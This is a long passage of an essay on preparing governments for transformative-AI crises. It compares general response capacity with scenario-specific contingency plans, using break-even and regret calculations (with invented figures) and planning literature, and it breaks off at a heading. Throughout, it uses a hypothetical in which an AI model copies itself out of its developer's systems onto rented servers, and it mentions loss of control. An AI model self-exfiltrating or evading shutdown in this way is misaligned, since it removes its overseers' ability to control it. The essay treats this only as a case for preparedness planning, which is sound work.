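# General response capacity and scenario-specific contingency plans for transformative AI

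## Two ways to prepare for an AI crisis

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The American research organisation RAND (2025) groups advanced AI with metallurgy, the steam engine and electricity. It says advanced AI could make many people richer, but warns that it could also disempower them and destabilise governments and infrastructure.

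People in governments, AI companies and charities who take the prospect of transformative AI seriously expect crises along the way, and they have two ways to prepare. They can build general capacity (short for generic response capacity), which is the people, relationships, channels, authority, money and trust that responders can use in many different crises. Or they can write contingency plans, each of which sets out the actions for one described scenario and names the person or office responsible for each action.

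Suppose a government can afford one of two things. The first is a permanent team of engineers who can examine any AI model and report within a day on what it can do and how it behaves. The second is a written procedure for a single event, in which a model has copied itself out of its developer's computers and now runs on servers rented from a cloud company. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use nearly this case in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to show that such a procedure has to settle who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible and whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need, such as the power to access the cloud company's systems or order a shutdown.

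Officials can work through those questions before a crisis, but they will do it badly during one, while the model is renting more machines. The engineers would be useful in that crisis and in many others, including some that no one has described, but they have no power to make a cloud company switch anything off. The procedure provides that power but has little other use.

The choice is harder for AI than for house fires, partly because time is shortest when decisions matter most, in the months or few years just before transformative AI (the crunch period). *Slowing AI*, a series of posts on delaying dangerous systems, gives reasons to think an extra month is worth more then than now: stronger models help with safety research, people can see more clearly what the critical systems look like, and governments are paying attention. Many of these advantages exist only if the people involved realise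 that transformative AI is near. Capabilities with long lead times, meaning they take longer to build than a crisis allows, have to be ready before the crunch period begins.

The other feature is deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. A fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn, though not which ones, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and new abilities can appear abruptly. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose team wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. His interviewer pointed out that some serious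 researchers think superhuman AI is much further off. Planners who rank scenarios by likelihood tend to leave out those whose likelihood they cannot estimate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors rate as rarer than once in 100,000 years.

### From general to specific

The engineers and the procedure sit some distance apart on a single scale, and most real investments fall somewhere along it.

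| Investment | Crises in which it helps | What responders still have to settle on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve fund | Almost any | What to buy, from whom, and who decides |
| Secure line to AI companies | Any in which a company knows something the government does not | What to ask, and what to do about the answer |
| Team that can examine any model in a day | Any that involves a model the team can get hold of | What to do about the findings |
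| Draft shutdown order | Those in which switching off a model would help | Which model, and whether to sign |
| Procedure for a model on rented servers | One scenario and its near relatives | Little, if the facts match |
| Stockpile of medicine for one pathogen | One disease | Who gets the doses first |

Measures further down the table cover a narrower range of crises but leave less work to do once a crisis begins. A government can turn a reserve fund into staff, laboratories and contracts during a crisis that lasts a year, but mostly cannot in one that lasts four days. A stockpile is useful from the first morning, but only if it suits the crisis.

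The draft shutdown order is hard to classify because it specifies the action but not the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues call this kind of action a "capability", meaning one thing a responder can do to one target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. They use "capacity" for how much of that ability a government has. A government can acquire a capability without assuming a particular reason for needing it, but it still has to guess that the action will matter.

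Planners can't expect much from either general capacity or scenario-specific plans alone. The procedure for an escaped model probably begins with engineers confirming that the program on the rented servers is the escaped model. But without an order drafted in advance, the engineers can only find the model and describe it. Published advice tends to combine the two approaches. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government fund its AI testing centre properly, improve the flow of information from developers, and do contingency planning for AI risk scenarios so that officials can act faster.

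In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "resilience" for an idea closely related to general capacity, a society's capacity to adapt to AI systems already in circulation. Their suggestions for an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure include spare capacity in the infrastructure and rapid repair plans. The spare capacity would be just as useful after a storm. Planners call a measure no-regret if it helps in many scenarios and does no serious harm in the rest. General measures are a natural place to look for no-regret ones, but the two categories only partly overlap. A standing power to shut down any computer system would be very general, but a government could do a great deal of harm with it.

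### Where the question came from

AI safety researchers discussed the question before governments did. In 2021 Eli Tyre, writing for people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), considered the idea that researchers will do most of the important alignment work in the last few years before the deadline. If so, he reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would be working in those years. He called this period "final crunch time" and described what its researchers would wish they already had.

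They would want to be close enough to the leading developers that their results could go into AI systems as companies deployed them. They would want to have learned the relevant fields beforehand, since there would be little time to study during the crunch. They would also want good research methods and the habit of learning new tools quickly. Tyre suggested practicing for a week or a month each year by working with no regard to cost, and finding out how much rest makes a person most productive. They would also need to stay stable enough under enormous pressure to make hard decisions sanely.

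Almost everything on this list is general capacity. Tyre described no particular crisis, and he had reason not to, since he expected the work to change once researchers had powerful systems to experiment on.

Kokotajlo's suggestion in the comments was closer to scenario-specific planning. He and others at AI Impacts, a research group, had talked about "fire drills" in which they would spend a day or a week pretending that a certain scenario had come true, but they never tried it. In his example, the AI company DeepMind has announced a system that passed the Turing test, a demonstration is a week away, two journalists want interviews and there is an emergency meeting at five o'clock. He also suggested a version without a scenario, in which people take their goals for the next two months and see how much they can do in a week.

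Another comment raised a problem for both approaches, which is deciding who declares that crunch time has begun. If people leave that open, they may spend much of the available time arguing about it. The usual remedy is to agree beforehand on a trigger, a condition that starts a plan when it is met.

By 2026 Kokotajlo's team had written a very specific plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, and estimated a 5 to 20% chance of anything like it happening. When asked why people should not simply muddle through, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they probably will, and cited the saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He said their odds of success depend heavily on how many possibilities they have thought through first.

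On 14 November 1957, President Eisenhower said that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", a version of a saying that, according to the Eisenhower Library, he had heard long before in the Army. He was speaking to a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, businessmen whom the government could call on in an emergency. He told them that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it would not happen the way they were planning. In the story behind the remark, as Joint Force Quarterly recounts it, Army planners chose maps of European battlegrounds for their exercises, and a few years later the fighting of 1914–1918 took place in the middle of the area those maps covered. Eisenhower concluded that the planners' skills outlasted their plans, but the story could equally show that they had picked the right scenario.

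### The argument from crises

The most direct case for writing specific plans comes from Joel Predd and his colleagues at RAND. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report Predd co-wrote, argues that AGI's effects could be very large but that nobody can say what specific form they will take. The US government is therefore unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. More probably, policy will evolve in response to crises and incidents. Officials cannot prevent policy from developing this way, but they can have a plan ready when a crisis comes. RAND's simulated crises, 52 runs across nine scenarios by Rich Girven's count, follow from this reasoning.

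Chorev and Predd (2025) give three historical examples in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East while he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. In each case, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those trends might take, so they had to rework their strategy in a hurry.

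These examples show that crises force officials to make decisions. They are weaker evidence that plans would have helped, because Chorev and Predd chose three cases in which officials had not planned, and none in which officials had a plan that misled them. Their argument also assumes that a plan will fit the crisis well enough to use, yet they begin by acknowledging that nobody can foresee the specifics. Mengesha and colleagues start from the same uncertainty but conclude that narrow preparations are a poor bet, because even the most probable scenario is unlikely to arrive as predicted.

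Work by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, also favours the planners. The institute finds that crises seldom create new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones, and it recommends preparing treaties and agreements in advance. If that is right, the alternative to a draft that fits badly is whatever else is ready at the time, rather than a draft that fits well.

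The second consideration comes from research on how operators of dangerous machinery think. According to *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), people who have built up expectations know what to look for and what to do, and the attention they save outweighs the effort of building those expectations. The report also warns that this kind of control easily handles disturbances within the range people have prepared for but can collapse quickly outside it. The finding concerns individuals and crews, and applying it to ministries is only an analogy, but it suggests that a plan's value depends on how the real event differs from the imagined one.

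### Three kinds of surprise

The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom SSM cites, list five forms of surprise, including an event for which people had no prior model, an event they expected at another time, and a problem of the expected kind but not the expected size. Three groups are enough for someone deciding between general capacity and contingency plans, because the groups differ in how well a written plan works.

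A scenario that planners foresaw may come at an unexpected time. For example, a model might copy itself to rented servers just as the plan describes, but two years before anyone thought it could. The plan's content would still be right, but its usefulness would depend on whether the agency had finished it, hired the staff it requires and obtained the legal powers it relies on. If the scenario instead comes after six quiet years, the plan's phone numbers may be wrong and the one official who understood the procedure may have retired. Contingency plans keep most of their value when only the timing is unexpected, provided someone maintains them.

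A crisis may also match a planned scenario but differ in its details. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but British preparations had not anticipated spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective. In the AI example, the model might copy itself onto thousands of private computers instead of rented servers, and then no cloud company could receive the order. The plan assumes that a company can switch the model off. This is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan is useless if it fails. Other details matter less, and the procedure would work about as well if the model came from a different developer.

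Extreme scale belongs here as well. Tom LoBianco, describing the work of Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who train emergency managers at Harvard, writes that American agencies handle thousands of wildfires a year almost as routine, but that a fire like those in Los Angeles in 2025 exceeds everything they have prepared for. Combinations of disasters, such as the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, also exceed what agencies have prepared for. A planner may have a sound plan for each disaster, but each plan assumes that everything else still works.

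Some events are not on anyone's list of scenarios. Hollnagel (2008), in *From regular threats to unexampled events*, presents the sociologist Ron Westrum's category of "unexampled" events, which people can hardly imagine beforehand and which exceed an organisation's whole experience. Responders to such events need to be able to organise themselves, devise remedies and watch whether the remedies work. Howitt and Leonard likewise say that leaders in a true crisis must improvise, and with agencies they rarely deal with. A contingency plan helps here only by accident, or through what people learned while writing it. Other events have no plan even though people can easily imagine them. Westrum describes these as threats so many and so varied that no organisation can prepare a standard response to each.

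Responders do not know at the start which kind of surprise they are facing. Health officials first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak, and LoBianco says this helped it spread. A plan for a familiar crisis can make that mistake easier to make because it gives responders something to do immediately.

Even after an event, people can disagree about whether it was foreseeable. Hollnagel cites the 11 September attacks as virtually impossible to imagine, while Chorev and Predd say they grew out of trends that policymakers could see. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US Secretary of Homeland Security said that the combination of catastrophes had exceeded the foresight of the planners and "maybe anybody's foresight". Three years earlier, the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* had run a five-part series on a direct hit from a major hurricane, which it considered only a matter of time.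 Almost any event can be counted as foreseen or unforeseen, depending on how closely it must match an earlier description. A planner who wants to learn from the next surprise therefore has to list the anticipated scenarios beforehand, in enough detail that someone else can check whether the event was among them.

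## When a general investment beats a specific plan

A government that can afford only one of the two, the team of engineers or the procedure for an escaped model, has to weigh four things: how likely the planned scenario is, how much damage it would do, how much the procedure would help if that scenario occurred, and how much the engineers would help in any crisis. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the figures in the worked example below are invented and only show how the choice depends on each quantity.

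### The break-even probability

Suppose that an AI crisis of some kind has begun. The procedure, plan A, cuts the losses by 60% if the crisis is the one it describes. Otherwise it cuts them by 5%, because a list of the right people to phone is useful in most emergencies. The engineers cost the same as the plan and cut the losses by 20% in any crisis. If p is the probability that the crisis matches the plan, the average savings are:

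- plan A: 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.55p
- general capacity: 0.20

The two are equal when p is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. Above this break-even probability, planning for the scenario beats spending the same money on general capacity.

Planners who cannot estimate p may still be able to tell whether it is above or below 27%. Two experts who put the scenario at 5% and 20% disagree fourfold, but both should hire the engineers. The probabilities of separate scenarios cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most three can each exceed 27%. If a ministry lists twenty equally damaging scenarios, at least seventeen fail the test.

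People can easily overstate p, because it counts only crises that match the plan closely enough for it to work. Officials might think that 40% of AI crises would involve an escaped model, and that half of those models would end up on private computers instead of rented servers. The procedure, which assumes rented servers, then fits 20% of crises, which is below the break-even point. Each assumption the plan depends on lowers p in this way. A looser plan would fit more crises but would probably do less in each of them, and if it cut the losses by only 35%, its break-even probability would rise to 50%. A plan can also mislead responders in a crisis it doesn't fit. If plan A made the losses 10% worse whenever its scenario did not occur, its break-even probability would be about 43%.

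The calculation so far assumes that every crisis does the same amount of damage. If the planned scenario is instead ten times as damaging as the others, and the loss in an ordinary crisis counts as 1, Plan A saves 6p + 0.05(1 − p) on average and capacity saves 2p + 0.20(1 − p). The two are equal when 4p = 0.15(1 − p), or when p is about 3.6%. A scenario with a 1 in 25 chance would therefore justify its own plan, even though the plan would be nearly useless in the other 24 cases out of 25.

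This is a strong argument for detailed plans, since people worry about transformative AI largely because of a few scenarios that would be far worse than the rest. But the argument holds only if the plan works as well in the extreme scenario as in an ordinary one. The 2025 Los Angeles fires give reason to doubt that it would, because they went beyond anything the agencies had prepared for. If plan A cut the tenfold loss by only 25%, and the engineers cut it by 20%, the break-even probability would go back up to about 23%.

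### Choosing without probabilities

Some planners will not accept even a rough estimate of p. Decision theory has rules for such planners, and a common one is minimax regret. *Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available option in hindsight. A planner who follows the rule finds the largest regret each option could produce and picks the option with the smallest.

The example now includes a second plan, plan B, for an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. Plan B works as well in its scenario as plan A does in its own. There are now three possible worlds, A, B and "other", each with a loss of 100 before anyone responds. The table shows the loss that remains after the response, with the regret in brackets.

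| Option | World A | World B | Other | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 (0) | 95 (55) | 95 (15) | 55 |
| Plan B | 95 (55) | 40 (0) | 95 (15) | 55 |
| General capacity | 80 (40) | 80 (40) | 80 (0) | 40 |

General capacity does better than a specific plan, scoring 40 against 55, where lower is better. It is never the best choice in a scenario that someone planned for, but it is never very far behind the best one.

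If world A is ten times worse, the remaining losses there are 400 with plan A, 950 with plan B and 800 with capacity. The largest regret for capacity rises to 400, while for plan A it is still 55, so plan A is clearly the better choice. The answer changes once world A is about 38% more damaging than the others, because the regret from relying on capacity there then reaches 55. Cautious, "robust" rules favour general preparation only when the scenarios are about equally bad, though people often expect them to favour it in general.

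Removing one option can also change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose no one has time to write plan B, although world B is as likely as before. Capacity is now the best option available in world B, so the largest regret for plan A falls to 15. The largest regret for capacity is still 40, so the planner should switch to plan A, even though neither plan A nor capacity has changed. Anyone who wants a particular answer from minimax regret can therefore make it much more likely by choosing which plans to list.

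Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed minimax regret, knew of several such faults. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists them, and one is that the rule can be too sensitive to very unlikely but very damaging events. In the example, a planner who uses it would choose plan A even if world A had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. If the chance were 1%, plan A would save about 11 on average and capacity would save about 22. Savage offered the rule as a rough guide for people who are unsure of the probabilities but certain that some of their options keep even the largest loss acceptably small. A government preparing for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, stop or contain an AI system, may have no such option.

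A simpler rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. It gives the same answers as minimax regret in both versions of the three-option example. Its critics complain that evidence hardly affects it. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a version of this complaint for decisions about whether to adopt a new treatment. When the data cannot fully settle the treatment's effect, people who follow maximin keep the status quo whatever the data show.

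### What to buy first

Governments rarely make this choice just once, starting from nothing. Suppose a government already employs the engineers and can afford one more investment. Plan A would raise the saving from 20% to 60% in its own scenario and add nothing elsewhere. A second team of engineers would add only 5 percentage points in every crisis, because it would mostly examine the same models as the first. The plan is the better purchase if 0.40p exceeds 0.05, so p must be above 12.5%. That threshold is less than half what it was when the government was starting from nothing, although the plan is the same.

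The order matters even more if the plan depends on the capacity, as the procedure for an escaped model depends on the engineers. Without them, the procedure might cut losses by only 30%, and it would be the better first purchase only if p were above 60%. This supports building a basic amount of general capacity first, then writing plans for the few scenarios that are likely or severe enough to justify them. How much capacity to build first depends on how quickly the returns fall. An agency with two overworked engineers might cut losses by another 15 percentage points in every crisis by hiring a second team, in which case it should hire the team unless p is above 37.5%.

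These percentages compare having something with not having it, but responders can sometimes get what they lack during a crisis. If the agency could hire the engineers in a month, hiring them beforehand would gain it one month of their work in a year-long crisis, but everything they could contribute in a four-day one. In the pilot of their rating exercise, Mengesha and colleagues judged that most of the capabilities they rated would take too long to build during a crisis. Biological and cyber crises were a partial exception, because existing institutions could improvise some of the response. The finding is provisional because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

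Both general and specific preparations vary in how long they take. It takes years to train staff and earn the trust of AI companies, but a finance ministry can set up a reserve fund fairly quickly. Among specific preparations, officials could perhaps draft the procedure for an escaped model in six weeks, while a factory might need a year to fill a stockpile. A planner who is short of money has reason to start with the slow preparations and leave the quick ones until there is more evidence about which scenario is coming. This approach depends on getting some warning, because six weeks is far too long to spend drafting a procedure once a model has escaped.

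### What can wait for AI to help

Advanced AI might shorten many lead times, which suggests postponing much more preparation. If aligned AI systems will soon be better than people at drafting laws, designing institutions and finding drugs, early human work on those things could be wasted. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this objection in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The "intelligence explosion" is their term for a period in which AI researchers compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

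MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some specific work is better left until later. Searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until AI makes the search much faster, after which the early results hardly matter. Nanotechnology and technologies for altering human preferences will probably come late in the AI transition, so preparing for them now has limited value, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts in them.

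Other work cannot wait. A challenge may arrive before AI is good enough to deal with it. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the stronger systems that might have undone the seizure. The opportunity to act may also pass. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and Forethought expects major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, nearly sixty years after the last significant one. Some processes are also slow, and AI would not necessarily speed them up much. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials take years to learn a subject, and most of the politicians and chief executives in office when the explosion begins will have got there earlier.

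Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, so they could agree in advance to share.

Some of the preparations that cannot wait are general, such as training officials, while others are highly specific, such as a power-sharing treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean towards measures that improve decisions across many challenges, since these also help with problems that nobody has thought of. They add targeted measures that look good in many possible futures. One of their general proposals is to let civil servants in sensitive posts use the strongest AI models, which they could not easily do in the United States or Britain when the paper came out. Plans to postpone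 work until AI can help depend on officials being allowed to use the AI and having enough experience to trust it when it is right.

They also propose a trigger for the start of the explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That would settle whether the crunch period had begun, if people could agree on how to measure how much of the labour had been automated.

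MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation has little downside if it turns out to be unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance. The comparison helps in deciding whether to prepare at all, but it helps less in choosing between preparations, because an official who spends a month on a space treaty cannot spend that month on a shutdown order.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

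The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for general capacity on broader grounds, in a debate about nuclear power and industrial chemicals. He contrasted anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, the ability to deal with unexpected trouble after it occurs. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter he wrote within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he called the choice a matter of balance but mostly favored resilience.

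He reasoned that far more harms could occur than ever will. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to the one that comes. It also hands the job to large organisations, whose uniform response to a surprise will probably be late and wrong. And it stops learning, because people find out what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. For energy policy, he recommended using several sources of power, so that a country could cope with the failure of any one without having predicted which would fail.

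Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. The sociologist James Short, who reviewed the book at length, gives the argument's main condition in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990): resilience is the better strategy unless people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. They need both because badly informed prevention may do more harm than good.

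Both halves of the condition appear in the worked example, predictability as p and knowing what to do as the 60% reduction in losses. If officials could foresee the scenario but had little idea how to handle it, plan A might cut losses by only 25%, and the scenario would then need a probability of 75% for the plan to beat the engineers. Plans do best when planners have both kinds of knowledge, and for new technology they usually lack at least one. The condition leaves out severity, which had the largest effect on the break-even point.

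The argument applies only partly to contingency plans. Wildavsky mainly attacked rules that keep a technology off the market until someone proves it harmless, and the greatest harm from such rules is that people miss out on the technology's benefits. A contingency plan forbids nothing until its trigger is met. It takes staff time and attention, and it may mislead, but no one has to give up a useful technology for it. Someone could accept everything Wildavsky wrote about regulation and still want many plans prepared in advance.

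Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer, new technologies must prevent more harm than they cause. Short, one of his critics, replied that some of the credit belongs to governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation, and that scientists discover many "new" hazards that had been there all along. He also pointed out that spare parts and backup systems protect people only if they fail independently. An agency that checked suspicious AI models using another copy of the same model would not have an independent backup.

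The most serious objection is that some errors can't be corrected. Trial and error works only if a society can try again, which it could not do after permanently losing control of its AI systems. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a slight error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. They saw no easy way to do this, because there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine and a society could exhaust itself preparing for them. In the letter a year later, Wildavsky favored preparing for only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he granted that relying on resilience alone would overload the people who have to respond.

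Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar technologies, where anticipation is hard or impossible, he thought a generic capacity for emergency response might be more cost-effective. Transformative AI is unfamiliar, which is a reason to prefer general capacity, but it is also possibly catastrophic, which is a reason to be wary of relying on that capacity.

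In the worked example, irreversibility by itself has a modest effect. If capacity, which acts after the event, saves nothing in the tenfold scenario, the break-even probability for plan A falls only from 3.6% to 2.4%. The objection is strong mainly because a permanent loss could be far more than ten times as large as the loss from an ordinary crisis. It supports prevention and plans triggered early enough to stop the error from becoming permanent, but not procedures that begin after the point of no return, which are as useless as engineers who arrive after it.

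Others doubt that resilience handles surprises better than conventional risk analysis does. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) found the two about equally suitable for the four kinds of threat in its title, although people have sometimes preferred resilience for them.

Wildavsky's reasoning is strongest for accidents that countries can survive. Brian Jackson of RAND makes this case about AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because no one can foresee how failures will combine. As companies add AI agents to such systems, Jackson expects a steady run of incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars, each well short of a national catastrophe. A country that recovers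 from them cheaply could end up ahead of one that built advanced AI first. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between radical abundance and human extinction, where people can learn from their errors.

### Robust decision making

Break-even probabilities and regret tables are easy to work out for two plans and three worlds, but a real planner has dozens of uncertain quantities and colleagues who disagree about all of them. Lempert and colleagues developed a method for this situation at RAND, called robust decision making. Their definition of deep uncertainty also includes disagreement about how actions lead to outcomes and how to value the results. They start from a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than following the usual procedure of predicting the future and then finding the best plan for it.

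1. The participants list the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success that different groups care about, and the possible relationships that connect these.
2. A computer model works out how each strategy performs in each of a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions. The analysts include any future that current knowledge does not rule out, and give none of them a probability at this stage.
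3. For each strategy in each future the analysts calculate the regret, which is the performance of the best strategy in that future minus the performance of this one. They repeat the calculation for each measure of success.
4. They search for futures in which a promising strategy has high regret, and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They change the strategy to deal with that weakness and test it again. Often the change is to make it adaptive, so that officials start with some actions, watch for particular developments and adjust in ways they have decided beforehand.
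6. When further changes stop helping, the decision-makers look at the futures in which the strategy still fails and decide whether to accept that risk. Probabilities can be useful here, because only a few uncertainties are left to argue about.

A robust strategy in this sense has small regret across a wide range of futures. It need not minimize worst-case regret, so a single extreme future does not determine the choice as it does under minimax regret. But decision-makers have to acknowledge which futures they are choosing to treat as unimportant.

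Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the world's economic and environmental development in the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy did well enough across the futures they generated. The strategy they finally favoured set environmental targets for the first ten years, adjusted policy every year to meet them, and let governments ease off if the cost rose too high. They then asked a group of experts to invent surprises and tested the strategy against them. They presented the work as a demonstration and made no policy recommendation.

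A water agency in Southern California later used the method on a real plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the agency's 2005 plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed when precipitation fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all together, though any one of these alone did little harm.

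The agency could have rewritten the plan around that combination. But with the same initial investments, the number of high-cost cases fell from about 120 to about 30 if the agency checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and corrected course when the gap passed a set threshold. The agency chose this adaptive version with some extra recycling and water storage, which left 25 high-cost cases. These are counts of cases in a model, so 25 out of 200 does not mean a one-in-eight chance of failure. The results suggest that a specific plan can gain much of the flexibility of general capacity if someone keeps monitoring conditions and has the authority to change the plan.

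Another study used the same approach and produced something close to a break-even probability. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and two government agencies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover afterwards. The agencies had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, but the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed it without anyone having to agree on how likely an attack was.

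For the government choosing between engineers and a procedure, the method would probably lead to a mixed strategy, with general capacity first and detailed plans added as evidence builds up. Officials would agree on signposts, which are observable events that show that an assumption is failing or that a plan needs revision. RAND's older method of assumption-based planning also uses signposts. Officials would then look for futures in which this strategy fails, such as those where the planned scenario is very damaging and arrives before they can finish the plan. To prevent that failure, they would prepare the slow parts of the plan now, such as the legal power to order a shutdown, and leave the rest until a signpost appears. A water agency can check for signposts every five years, but in a crunch period of a few months, officials may see the signpost and the crisis in the same week.

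Lempert and colleagues warn that their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is too narrow, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters. The second step is also harder for AI. The water agency had a computer model of its water system, but Mengesha and colleagues, who apply the method to AI crises, have to rely on people's ratings of what would help.

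## Rating government capabilities against many AI scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to find out which investments stay useful across many AI crises. Working in the summer 2026 cohort of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the five researchers collected a library of scenarios and listed 65 capabilities a government might need. They then began rating how much each capability would help in each scenario. They took the approach from defence planners, who had needed to prepare for wars they could not predict.

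### Planning without a single enemy

For nearly four decades, starting with Robert McNamara's time as secretary, the US Defense Department based its force requirements on one or two "point scenarios". Each was a war against a named enemy, with fixed assumptions about warning time, allies and the size of the opposing army. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, published in 2002 by Paul Davis of RAND, describes the practice as a trick that had served reasonably well. It explains that the trick worked because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight it could do many other things. The trick stopped working in the 1990s, when officials replaced the Soviet Union in the scenarios with Iraq and North Korea.

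Davis's alternative is capabilities-based planning, which means choosing, under uncertainty and within a limited budget, capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges. Planners list many possible conflicts and vary the details of each, such as the strength of the allies, the amount of warning and the morale of the troops. Davis found that these details often matter more than which enemy is involved. Varying them also shows that a supposed worst case can be easy in ways nobody has noticed. For example, assembling a huge army gives the other side warning, so a country that has prepared only for a huge army may do badly against a small one that attacks at once.

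He wanted planners to keep using scenarios. He thought they needed concrete cases to worry about creatively, and nobody seriously proposed spending almost $400 billion a year as insurance against the abstract possibility of a threat. But he objected that officials had come to treat their illustrative scenarios as the wars they would fight. His argument also counts against building general capacity with no scenarios in mind, because the builders would have nothing to test it on.

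### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied capabilities-based planning to civil emergencies. It started from 15 National Planning Scenarios written by the White House's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how DHS listed the tasks that responders would have to perform in each scenario and merged the duplicates, which left just over 1,600. DHS then picked out about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or emergency public information, to form the Target Capabilities List.

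Some state and local officials complained that nobody had ranked the scenarios by risk and that too many were about terrorism. DHS replied that it had chosen the scenarios to cover the range of tasks responders might have to do, so it didn't need to rank them. Mengesha and colleagues agree with the critics and say the choice skewed the list towards terrorism.

GAO's analysis suggests that the skew was smaller than one would expect. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in natural and accidental disasters as well as in attacks. DHS officials estimated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. Five of the six capabilities that applied only to terrorism were for preventing attacks, such as analysing intelligence. One expert told GAO that the responders at the Pentagon on 11 September were carrying out five ordinary routines at once: a plane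 crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

This is good evidence that much of emergency response is general, even when planners derive it from a narrow set of scenarios. But it is weaker than it looks, because the count depends on how broadly officials worded each capability. The 30 include bomb disposal and decontamination after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which a town that mainly suffers floods would seldom use. The emphasis on terrorism may have done more harm through grants than through the list, which did not determine where the money went. DHS agencies had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments in four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism, and local officials told the auditors that they looked for equipment they could also use in the emergencies they regularly had.

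Mengesha and colleagues also complain that DHS kept a fixed set of scenarios from the mid-2000s, which continued to shape the capabilities list long after the threats had changed. General capacity can therefore become outdated, much as a contingency plan can, if nobody revisits the scenarios used to justify it.

### Britain's assessment

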